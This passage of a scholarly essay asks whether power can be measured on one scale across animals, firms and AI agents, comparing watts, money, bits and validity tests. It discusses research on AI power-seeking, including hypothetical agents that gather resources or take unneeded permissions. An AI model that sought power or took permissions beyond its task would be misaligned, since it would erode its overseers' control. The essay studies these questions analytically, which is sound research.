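A watt is the same for an animal as for a machine, so the two are easy to put in one table. The range for bryozoans comes from measurements by Schuster and colleagues, and the other values are round estimates. The estimates for the person and the elephant use Kleiber's rule that a mammal's resting metabolism in watts is about 3.4 × (mass in kilograms)^0.75. The data centre estimate assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and the smelter estimate assumes 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium.

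| | Energy use, in watts |
|---|---|
| Young bryozoan colony | 0.0000003 to 0.000002 |
| Resting person of 70 kg | 80 |
| Resting elephant of 4 tonnes | 1,700 |
| AI data centre with 100,000 chips | 150,000,000 |
| Smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes of aluminium a year | 480,000,000 |

An elephant uses about 21 times as much energy as a person, though a person uses nearly three times as much per kilogram. Neither comparison explains why people can confine elephants in zoos. Vermeij would include the energy that people use through technology, but it is often unclear who should be credited with that energy. If we credited it to whoever operates the machine, a bus driver with a 200-kilowatt engine would count as more powerful than a prime minister at a desk.

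Wattage can also give the wrong ranking when one party destroys the other. If each bacterium in an infection uses a trillionth of a watt, ten billion of them use a hundredth of a watt, while their host uses 80 watts. The infection may still kill the host. Vermeij's claim is about change, so he could reply that the bacteria gain energy while the host loses it. But measuring energy after the outcome can only show who won. To predict the winner, a researcher would need to know some property of the bacteria that watts don't measure, such as a toxin they produce.

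The smelter uses 24 times as much energy as a bank whose offices and computers use 20 megawatts, but nearly all of it goes into separating aluminium from its ore. If the smelter depends on the bank's loans, the bank may be able to close it by refusing to renew them. The smelter could also increase its power-to while using less energy. If better equipment let it use 13 megawatt-hours per tonne instead of 14, its consumption would fall by about 34 megawatts. At £50 per megawatt-hour, it would save £15 million a year, which it could spend on anything.

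An agent that suggests recipes and one that can switch off a city's water supply might run on identical chips and use the same amount of electricity. The second has more power because of its permissions, which require hardly any energy.

Energy meets some of Perrin's conditions. Researchers can measure it separately, with an electricity meter or an oxygen sensor, although for fossils they have to infer it from size and anatomy. The results are in one unit and can disagree with other measures of success, as they did for the bryozoans. But energy fails the first condition, that the same quantity appear in every bridge law, because no equation gives fighting ability, a markup or POWER as a function of watts.

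Even joules are not fully interchangeable. A joule of electricity can run a chip, but a joule of heat in lukewarm water can't do much. As Hall and McWhirter recount, the ecologist Howard Odum tried to correct for this by counting all the energy of one kind that went into making energy of another kind, which he called "emergy". Critics asked how far back the count should go. The coal in a power station came from plants that grew in ancient sunlight, and the count has no obvious stopping point.

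### Trade and the single dimension of money

Money has a better claim to be a common unit, because people already use it to compare things as different as a haircut and a house. The 2024 essay *Three Notions of “Power”* explains why, and why money covers only part of what people mean by power. Each of its three notions has a historical example:

- Dominance: Zhu Di, a fifteenth-century emperor of China, received gifts and shows of submission from foreign envoys. He often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own.
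- Bargaining power: Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion when it had 13 employees. Systrom presumably became very rich but commanded few people.
- Getting what one wants: Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his family with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France, with all his wealth and authority, died of smallpox that year.

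The essay argues that trade reduces bargaining power to a single dimension. With enough traders and goods, a chain of exchanges can usually move a little value from any trader to any other. Every good then has a price, and every trader has a budget. For example, suppose Ann has ten eggs and Ben has two loaves. Without trade we cannot rank them, because only Ann can make an omelette and only Ben can make toast. If eggs sell for 20p and loaves for £2, Ann has £2 and Ben has £4, so Ben can buy anything Ann can and more. In Tarsney's terms, Ben's range of options includes Ann's. Money thus turns a partial order into a complete one, at least for things on sale.

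The ranking depends on the prices. If eggs rise to 50p, Ann's food is worth £5 and Ben's is still worth £4, although neither has gained or lost any food.

Money also leaves out anything that nobody sells. In 1774 a rich person could pay a doctor for inoculation with smallpox itself, which was dangerous, but nobody sold the safer cowpox method. Hardly anyone knew about it, and a buyer could not have told the few who did from the many frauds. Jesty had to work out the method himself. The essay concludes that the ability to get what one wants has many dimensions, because being able to immunize a family does not help a person prove a theorem. It allows one possible exception, a general skill at solving problems that nobody understands yet.

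The essay describes dominance as a crude way for animals to avoid damaging fights, and predicts that more capable agents will rely on it less. A comment below it objects that dominance will remain crucial because it underlies law, defence and taxation. The objection has merit, since Systrom's fortune is worth something only while courts and police stop other people from taking it.

Even for things money can buy, there is no fixed exchange rate between money and the formal measures of power-to. Suppose a travel agent sells ten holidays, priced at £100, £200 and so on up to £1,000, and each customer will choose one. A customer with £500 has five options and one with £1,000 has ten. If we treat each holiday as a lasting end state, with independent uniform rewards, the first customer's POWER is 5/6 (0.83) and the second's is 10/11 (0.91). If every holiday cost £500, both customers would have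 ten options and a POWER of 0.91. A researcher would therefore need the whole price list and a distribution of goals to convert pounds into POWER.

### Is political power a currency?

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons proposed in the 1960s that power does for politics what money does for the economy. Money saves people from bartering. Parsons thought power similarly saves citizens from trading a particular vote for a particular decision, because they give a government general support and it takes general responsibility for governing. *The Concept of Influence* describes both money and political power as specialized languages.

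Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), replied that political power lacks the feature of money that matters most for measurement, a common standard of value. In an economy with 500,000 kinds of goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, for a total of about 125 billion exchange rates. Money replaces them with a single list of prices. Politics has no such list, so nobody can look up how many votes in parliament are worth one army division. Baldwin concluded that measuring political power is like measuring purchasing power in an economy without money.

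Baldwin also thought Parsons had confused power with the means of exercising it. Money is a resource, while purchasing power is a relation between a buyer and a seller. An American coin, for example, gives its owner no purchasing power at a French vending machine. The closest political equivalent to money Baldwin could find was a symbol of office, such as a sheriff's badge. A police uniform gives even an impostor some power, at least for a while.

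Parsons admitted that power is harder to measure than money and attributed this to the hierarchical nature of political systems. Baldwin argued instead that people have agreed to value goods in money but have not agreed on a standard for political resources, even though tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs and gold. Baldwin suggested that prehistoric people might have found political power easier to measure than the value of goods, if they agreed to judge power by physical strength.

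Agreement alone would not create a common unit of power. The price of a loaf is informative because people can get a loaf for that amount. If political scientists agreed that one exam was worth three parked cars, Dahl still could not have exchanged his influence over students for influence over New Haven's drivers. The agreed rate would let political scientists add up the scores, but it would not show that the scores measured the same thing.

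In a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin points out that a country's power may grow on one dimension, such as the number of issues it covers, while shrinking on another, such as reliability. Resources also differ in fungibility, or how easily something useful for one purpose can serve another. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless when a commander needs conventional ones and there is no time to reload. Baldwin counts money, time and information among the more fungible resources but denies that any of them provides a standard for adding up the rest.

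Within a market, money comes close to satisfying Perrin's conditions. Budgets and prices are observable and share one unit, and the budget equation gives what a buyer can afford. That equation could turn out to be wrong, for example if sellers refused to serve some customers. Outside markets there are no budgets or prices to observe. A baboon cannot sell its rank, and in Parker's equation for animal contests the value of a resource is measured in offspring.

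Money does not directly measure even market power. The Lerner index divides a firm's markup over marginal cost by its price, so the result has no monetary unit, and a street trader may have the same index as a drug company. A bridge law links the markup to profit as a share of revenue, but it also requires the ratio of average to marginal cost. If an AI agent spends from its company's account, the balance does not measure the agent's own power.

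### How many bits is a door?

Information seems more general than money because it needs no market, but the number of bits depends on how someone divides the world into states. Suppose a caretaker can put a door in any position. If the model has two states, open and closed, the caretaker has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If it divides the same door's positions into eight states, the caretaker has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

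Changing the description can also reverse a ranking. A second caretaker controls two lamps, each either on or off. The four possible combinations give this caretaker 2 bits of empowerment. That is more than the first caretaker has if we model the door as having two positions (1 bit), but less if we model it as having eight (3 bits).

One remedy is to count only the positions that a person can reliably produce. Suppose the caretaker can aim for any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, but the door may end up as much as 5 degrees off. Ten settings, at 0, 10, 20 degrees and so on, can then be told apart, which gives 3.3 bits. If the error is at most half a degree, there are 91 settings, or 6.5 bits. The count now depends on a measurable error instead of the researcher's choice, so it better meets Perrin's second condition, that every other term be measured separately. But the caretaker with the more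 precise door would have more bits than someone who decides which of six hospital wards to lock, since six wards, each locked or unlocked, have 64 combinations, or 6 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues define the states by the agent's own sensors, which gives the researcher less freedom in choosing them. But a caretaker with sharper eyes could then have more bits than another who moves the door equally well.

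Bits fit the biological and economic measures badly. A stag that could win or concede a fight at will would have 1 bit of influence over the result, whether the prize was a mouthful of grass or a season's mating. Suppose a bakery can charge from £1.60 to £2.00. If it prices in pennies, it has 41 prices to choose from, or 5.4 bits. If it prices in steps of 10p, it has five, or 2.3 bits. If it charges £2.00 and has a marginal cost of £1.60, its markup is 1.25 in both cases.

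Two quantities can also share a unit without being the same quantity. Physicists measure both energy and torque, the turning effect of a force, in newton-metres, but nobody adds the energy in a battery to the torque on a bolt. Empowerment and capability-based power are both measured in bits, yet they gave opposite rankings for the board of useless switches, and the chain of bounds between them does not provide a general way to convert one into the other.

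There is an exact link between information, money and fitness in one narrow setting, which follows from work on gambling that John Kelly published in 1956. A gambler bets on a fair coin and receives double any stake placed on the correct side. Before each toss, the gambler gets a tip that is right 90 per cent of the time. The tip carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the result. The best policy for long-run growth is to put 90 per cent of the money on the side that the tip favours and 10 per cent on the other. The money then grows by a factor of 1.8 when the tip is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, and the average of the logarithms is

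0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53

So the gambler's wealth grows by 0.53 doublings per toss, which equals the number of bits in the tip. The same calculation works for an annual plant that produces two kinds of seed, one for wet years and one for dry, if each seed leaves two plants in the right kind of year and none in the wrong one. If wet and dry years were equally likely, a weather cue that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise the logarithm of the plant's geometric mean fitness by 0.53.

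This is a genuine bridge law, and a test could show it to be false. But it concerns what an agent learns about the world, whereas empowerment concerns what an agent can change. The gambler can't use the tip to influence the coin, nor can the plant use the cue to influence the rain. With other payoffs, the same 0.53 bits might add much less to growth, or nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the tip was.

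## Is power one construct, several, or a role that different things fill?

Watts, pounds and bits all failed as a common unit of power, but this does not show that biologists, economists and AI researchers are measuring different things. People could tell hot water from cold long before anyone had a thermometer. There are four main views about what the measures have in common:

- The one-ability view: power is a single ability, and each field measures it in its own way.
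- The several-constructs view: the fields measure different properties that happen to share a name.
- The role view: power is whatever widens what an agent can achieve, and different things do this in different domains.
- The family view: the uses of "power" overlap without sharing any one feature, and the word loses much of its content when someone forces it onto a single scale.

### Two farms

Suppose two farms share a reservoir that holds 100 units of water. Farm X has 60 units, but its soil suits only barley and wheat. Farm Y has 40 units, and its soil suits beans, carrots, onions and potatoes. Each farm grows one crop a year and has enough water for any crop its soil suits.

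| Measure | Farm X | Farm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the water | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 2 |
| Average value of the best crop, with uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Average chance of bringing about an event | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Average value of the best crop, if only barley and wheat have any value | 0.67 | 0 |

The third row assumes that each crop's value to the farmer is an independent random number between 0 and 1, so the averages are 2/3 and 4/5. The fourth uses a measure that Tarsney rejects as a general guide to what agents will do. For every possible set of outcomes, it finds the highest probability with which the agent could bring about one of them, then averages these probabilities. Six crops make 64 sets. Farm X can guarantee the 48 that include barley or wheat, and Farm Y can guarantee 60.

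Farm X has more water, but Farm Y scores higher on the next three measures. Farm X scores higher again in the last row, which uses the same formula as the third row. Only the farmer's goals have changed, perhaps because the local buyers are all breweries and bakeries. More accurate measurements of soil and water would therefore not help anyone choose between those two rows. If nothing is known about the farmer, each of the six crops is equally likely to be the favourite, so two thirds of farmers would do better on Farm Y.

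### One ability or several constructs?

The one-ability view can explain why the share of water disagrees with the other measures. Water is only a resource, and Farm X can't use the extra, so counting it as power would be the vehicle fallacy.

The best argument for this view is that researchers can describe any agent by the outcomes it could bring about and how reliably it could do so. Tarsney does this with sets of lotteries, which can be specified without saying what the agent is made of. Resource-holding potential would then measure one part of an animal's power, its ability to win fights, and an index of voting power would measure one part of a voter's power, the ability to affect whether proposals pass. Vinten (2025) also writes in *Power* that political theorists increasingly agree that an agent can have power without using it.

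Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, similarly argues that, among people, power-to and power-over are aspects of a single concept of social power because both depend on social relations. A baker, for example, can sell bread only if other people supply flour and don't rob the shop. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on one another in this way but regards this as a fact about society, not about the concept of power, and still treats power as an ability.

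But even if "power" means the same thing in two cases, we may not be able to measure both on one scale. Vinten thinks that "power" has the same meaning when we talk about an acid's power to dissolve metal and a king's power to dissolve parliament, although the king can choose not to use his. Yet nobody could say whether the acid or the king has more power. Similarly, the length of one carpet and the width of another are both facts about size, but to tell which carpet is bigger we need both dimensions of each and a formula for area. No such formula exists for combining an ability to win fights with an ability to raise prices.

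The several-constructs view relies on cases in which one property changes and another does not, which could not happen if the two were the same quantity. A vasectomy reduces a stag's fitness to zero without making it any weaker in a fight. When a drug company's patent expires, its markup may collapse although it can still make every product it could make before. Adding useless switches to a board raises a person's empowerment but not their chance of attaining any goal.

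These cases show that the measures are not interchangeable. Each could still measure part of a larger ability, as length and width are parts of size. But until someone finds a rule for combining the parts, researchers have to treat them as separate constructs, much as Riker did with definitions of political power. Separate constructs can still affect one another. Winning fights may lead a stag to have more offspring, and a correlation between rank and fitness would then be a finding about stags rather than evidence that the two are the same.

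### A role that different things fill

On the role view, things count as power because of their effect, as poisons do. Arsenic and cyanide damage the body in different ways, and chocolate can kill a dog in quantities that would not harm a person, but all three can poison. Similarly, a password, a patent or a pair of antlers can each widen what some agent can achieve. Bales adopts Carlsmith's definition, which describes a role of this kind, and gives money and technologies for computing and generating energy as examples of things that fill it.

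The role view explains why resources are an unreliable measure of power. Another 20 units of water would add nothing to what Farm X can grow, but might let a farm in a desert grow its first crop.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of this kind make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also worth having if we give up nothing to get them, but that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to dance the Macarena. Parietti, in *On the Concept of Power*, makes a related complaint about political theory, where most definitions amount to saying that people have power if they can do things.

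Tarsney replies that the results about power still predict what losses and risks agents will accept. Suppose the owner of Farm Y could treat the soil to grow barley as well, but the treatment might ruin the land. If barley is worth 1 to the owner, the best of the present crops 0.8 and ruined land 0, the owner should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. An owner who prefers potatoes to barley should accept no risk. If a change widens an agent's range in every direction, any agent that cares about anything should accept some risk to get it. The theory also explains why survival and free information are useful to so many agents, which a list of useful things would not.

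This reply shows that the role view has some content, but it doesn't distinguish money from candles. A free box of candles also adds an option, so it counts as a gain in power under Tarsney's simplest definition. Money differs because, where there are markets, it adds far more options, and more agents would take large risks to get it. That is a fact about markets and can't be derived from any definition of power. For the same reason, we can infer very little about what fills the role for an AI agent from the fact that antlers fill it for stags.

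Gallow, like Thorstad, points out that something useful to have may not be worth pursuing. An AI that wanted only to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources. Gallow assigns random desires to an imaginary superintelligence and calculates that it would lean towards only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. It leans towards these only in the sense that it picks them more often than it would by choosing at random. Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in any ordinary sense.

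These results are compatible with Tarsney's, because Tarsney's simplest definitions of power rarely apply to real choices.

### A loose family

Some concepts have no single defining feature. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, call these "Ballung" concepts, from a German word for a dense cluster, and use civil war as an example. A common definition requires fighting inside a country, an active national government, effective resistance and a minimum number of deaths. Scholars can set the thresholds in many ways, and some civil wars resemble other kinds of conflict more than they resemble one another.

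They recommend representing such a concept with a table of indicators. A researcher can then rank two cases only if one is at least as good on every indicator and better on some. Farm X has more water and Farm Y has more crops, so the researcher cannot rank them.

To get a ranking anyway, people often combine the indicators into an index. For example, we could average each farm's share of the water with its share of the six possible crops. With equal weights, Farm Y scores 0.53 and Farm X scores 0.47. If water counts for 70 per cent of the score, Farm X ranks higher, with 0.52 to Farm Y's 0.48. Cartwright and Runhardt argue that for Ballung concepts no set of weights makes sense for every purpose, so an index partly reflects an arbitrary choice.

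Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games have overlapping similarities but nothing common to them all, and Vinten applies this idea to power. We can often replace "power" with "ability", but not in "the power of love". "Influence" is also close in meaning to "power", but Van Gogh has had enormous influence without ever being powerful. Vinten agrees with the political theorist Steven Lukes that the search for a single concept is "illusory".

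The family view is probably right about ordinary speech, but researchers do not have to use the word in its ordinary sense. Studies of civil war in general found little or no correlation with ethnic diversity, but the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis found a relation when he studied only ethnic civil wars. Cartwright and Runhardt describe this as a trade-off, because a narrower concept may predict better but leave out some of what people cared about. They also warn that having too many measures makes it hard to build on earlier studies and easy to report only the measure that gives a convenient answer.

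### Is power essentially contested?

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with respectable arguments on several sides. Gallie imagines a game like skittles with no scores and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call their team the champion because they think it plays best.

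In Gallie's account, using a contested concept must mean crediting someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently in importance, and it must be able to change unpredictably. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and defend its own use against theirs. Gallie's real-world examples are art, democracy, social justice and religious traditions.

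Lukes extended the idea to power. On Lukes's account, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and people disagree about interests for moral and political reasons. Suppose a factory fills a town with smoke and no resident complains. Someone who judges interests by the policies people openly support will see no exercise of power. Someone who also counts hidden wishes will see it if the residents are silent because they fear for their jobs. A third observer might see it even if the residents are content, arguing that the factory has shaped what they want and that they would choose clean air if they could choose freely.

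The argument applies well to power over people, but much less well to the measures that biologists and economists use. Gallie suspected that no purely naturalistic concept would meet all the conditions, and someone who reports a markup of 1.25 or an ability to win fights need not be crediting anyone with a valued achievement. Biologists and economists also rarely argue with each other about who uses "power" correctly.

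Gallie adds that a concept is contested, rather than confused, only if its rival users are trying to follow a common model. Many democratic movements, for example, have claimed inspiration from the French Revolution. Research on stags, monopolies and reward functions has no obvious common model. Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, thinks Lukes should have gone further and accepted that power is several related concepts, including power-to, power-over and domination.

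Value judgements do enter some of the formal measures, for example when a researcher chooses which goals count towards capability-based power.

### The grid of traits and methods

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether several measures capture one construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a grid. They look for four things:

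1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree to a substantial degree.
2. They agree more closely than measures that share neither a trait nor a method.
3. They agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits have the same pattern of relations to one another whichever method the researcher uses.

The first is evidence of convergent validity, and the others are evidence of discriminant validity.

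One of their examples concerns whether people have a general attitude to authority. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses had a correlation of 0.64, but the interview itself had apparently produced much of this agreement. Attitudes to bosses and peers had a correlation of 0.76, even though peers are not authority figures. On a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlation between attitudes to fathers and bosses was only 0.23, and people's attitudes to bosses on the checklist had a correlation of −0.10 with their attitudes to bosses in the interview.

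Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in a 1937 study of laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of either one. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with a different apparatus had a correlation of only 0.48. The wheel seems to have measured something about running in addition to hunger or thirst. A judge model that grades AI agents for both power-seeking and deception could similarly make the two look more closely related than they are, if it tends to give high grades for both to any transcript that looks suspicious.

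### Would a score mean the same thing for a stag and a firm?

Measures that pass these tests in one group may still fail when researchers compare groups. A comparison also needs measurement invariance, which means that the measures capture the same construct in the same way in each group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, review how researchers test for it. The usual model gives each indicator, such as a person's answer to a survey question, the equation

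score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The indicators that reflect the construct | Nothing numerical |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relations between the construct and other variables |
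| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |

Suppose one clinic's scales are accurate and another's read 3 kilograms too high. Doctors can compare how much weight the patients at each clinic have gained, but not their average weights. If the second clinic's scales read in pounds and nobody knew, even the gains would be misleading.

The usual measures of power do not reach the lowest level of measurement invariance, because biologists, economists and AI researchers use different indicators. For example, economists use the Lerner index to measure a firm's market power, while biologists use Elo ratings to rank animals by the outcomes of their fights. Invariance often fails even between groups of people. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports 174 new tests, of which only 26 per cent reached scalar invariance and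 58 per cent failed completely.

### A possible study

Researchers could create common indicators by putting different agents in situations with the same structure. A feasible study might use rats in an arena, people running companies in a simulated market, and AI agents in a closed computer system. Each agent could aim for any of four results, such as reaching one of four food dishes, launching one of four products or saving a file in one of four folders. The experimenters would open and close the routes to these results, and would let some agents open and close a rival's routes. They would also vary each agent's stock of food, cash or computing time independently, so that the study included cases like Farm X.

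The researchers could then measure both power-to and power-over by three methods:

- Trials: the experimenters make each result the agent's goal in turn, using food, payments or instructions, and record how often it succeeds. For power-over, the goal is to make the rival end up with a particular result.
- Resistance: a rival tries to stop the agent, and the experimenters record what share of the rival's resources this takes. For power-over, the rival tries to escape the agent's control.
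- Ratings: observers who don't know which routes are open watch recordings and judge what the agent could do and how much it could affect its rival.

Assigning the goals would keep differences in ability from being confused with differences in what the agents want. To meet Perrin's condition that the values could have disagreed, the researchers should also use the rats and companies to work out a formula that predicts resistance from success in the trials, and publish it before testing it on the AI agents.

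| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The methods agree in every group, loadings and intercepts match, and the formula works for AI agents | One ability |
| The methods agree within each group, but the loadings differ and the formula fails | Several constructs, or a role with no common scale |
| The methods disagree even within a group | A loose family, or poor measures |

The answer might also be mixed, with companies and AI agents comparable to each other but not to rats. Leitgöb and colleagues describe statistical methods for finding such subsets. Telling the one-ability view from the role view would be harder. If computing time gave AI agents more options while extra food gave rats none, that would fit the role view, but it could also fit the one-ability view, because one quantity can have different causes in different places. The formula's success or failure would be more informative.

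The experimenters would build every situation on the same plan, so some of the agreement might come from that plan, as it did in the 2026 simulation that compared empowerment with capability-based power. The resistance tests and the ratings would reduce this problem because neither follows mathematically from the trials.

Even a clear success would apply only to small artificial situations unless the study also included the measures each field already uses. The researchers could record which rats win contests, which unneeded permissions AI agents take, and each company's Lerner index, which they could calculate exactly because they would set the marginal costs. If companies with a high Lerner index did no better at their assigned goals than the others, studies of markups would remain poor evidence about power-to, even if the new measures performed well.

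### Comparisons that need no common unit

Researchers can make many comparisons without such a study. Biologists can rank the baboons in a troop by David's score, and economists can rank firms by their Lerner indexes if they can estimate marginal cost. These rankings have their own weaknesses, but neither requires knowing how a baboon's power compares with a firm's. Within a domain, researchers can also ask whether agents give up something they value to rise in the ranking.

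A direct conflict can show who has power over whom in a particular matter. Zookeepers have power over an elephant's confinement because they can confine it and it cannot confine them, and we can establish this without measuring power in watts. The keepers might still lose a different conflict, such as an unarmed fight.

Comparisons by inclusion can also work across domains when the agents' options concern the same things. Cartwright and Runhardt describe a version by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person's capability set contains all the combinations of things that the person could do or be. If your set contains every worthwhile life in mine and some others, you have more freedom than I do. If each of us could live a worthwhile life that the other could not, the definition does not rank us. Similarly, if a clerk and an AI agent can issue the same refunds equally reliably, but only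 the agent can cancel orders, the agent has more power-to in that shop.

The same method works for comparing one agent at two times, and for people as well as machines. Bales uses "incapacitation" for a loss of people's power to build a flourishing life, including their ability to get food and shelter and to form social connections. If people could do everything they can do now except choose where to live, they would have lost power-to, and we could show this without measuring the AI system's power. The comparison is inconclusive if AI systems also bring people new options, such as cures for diseases, because someone would then have to decide how much a cure is worth compared with being able to choose where to live.
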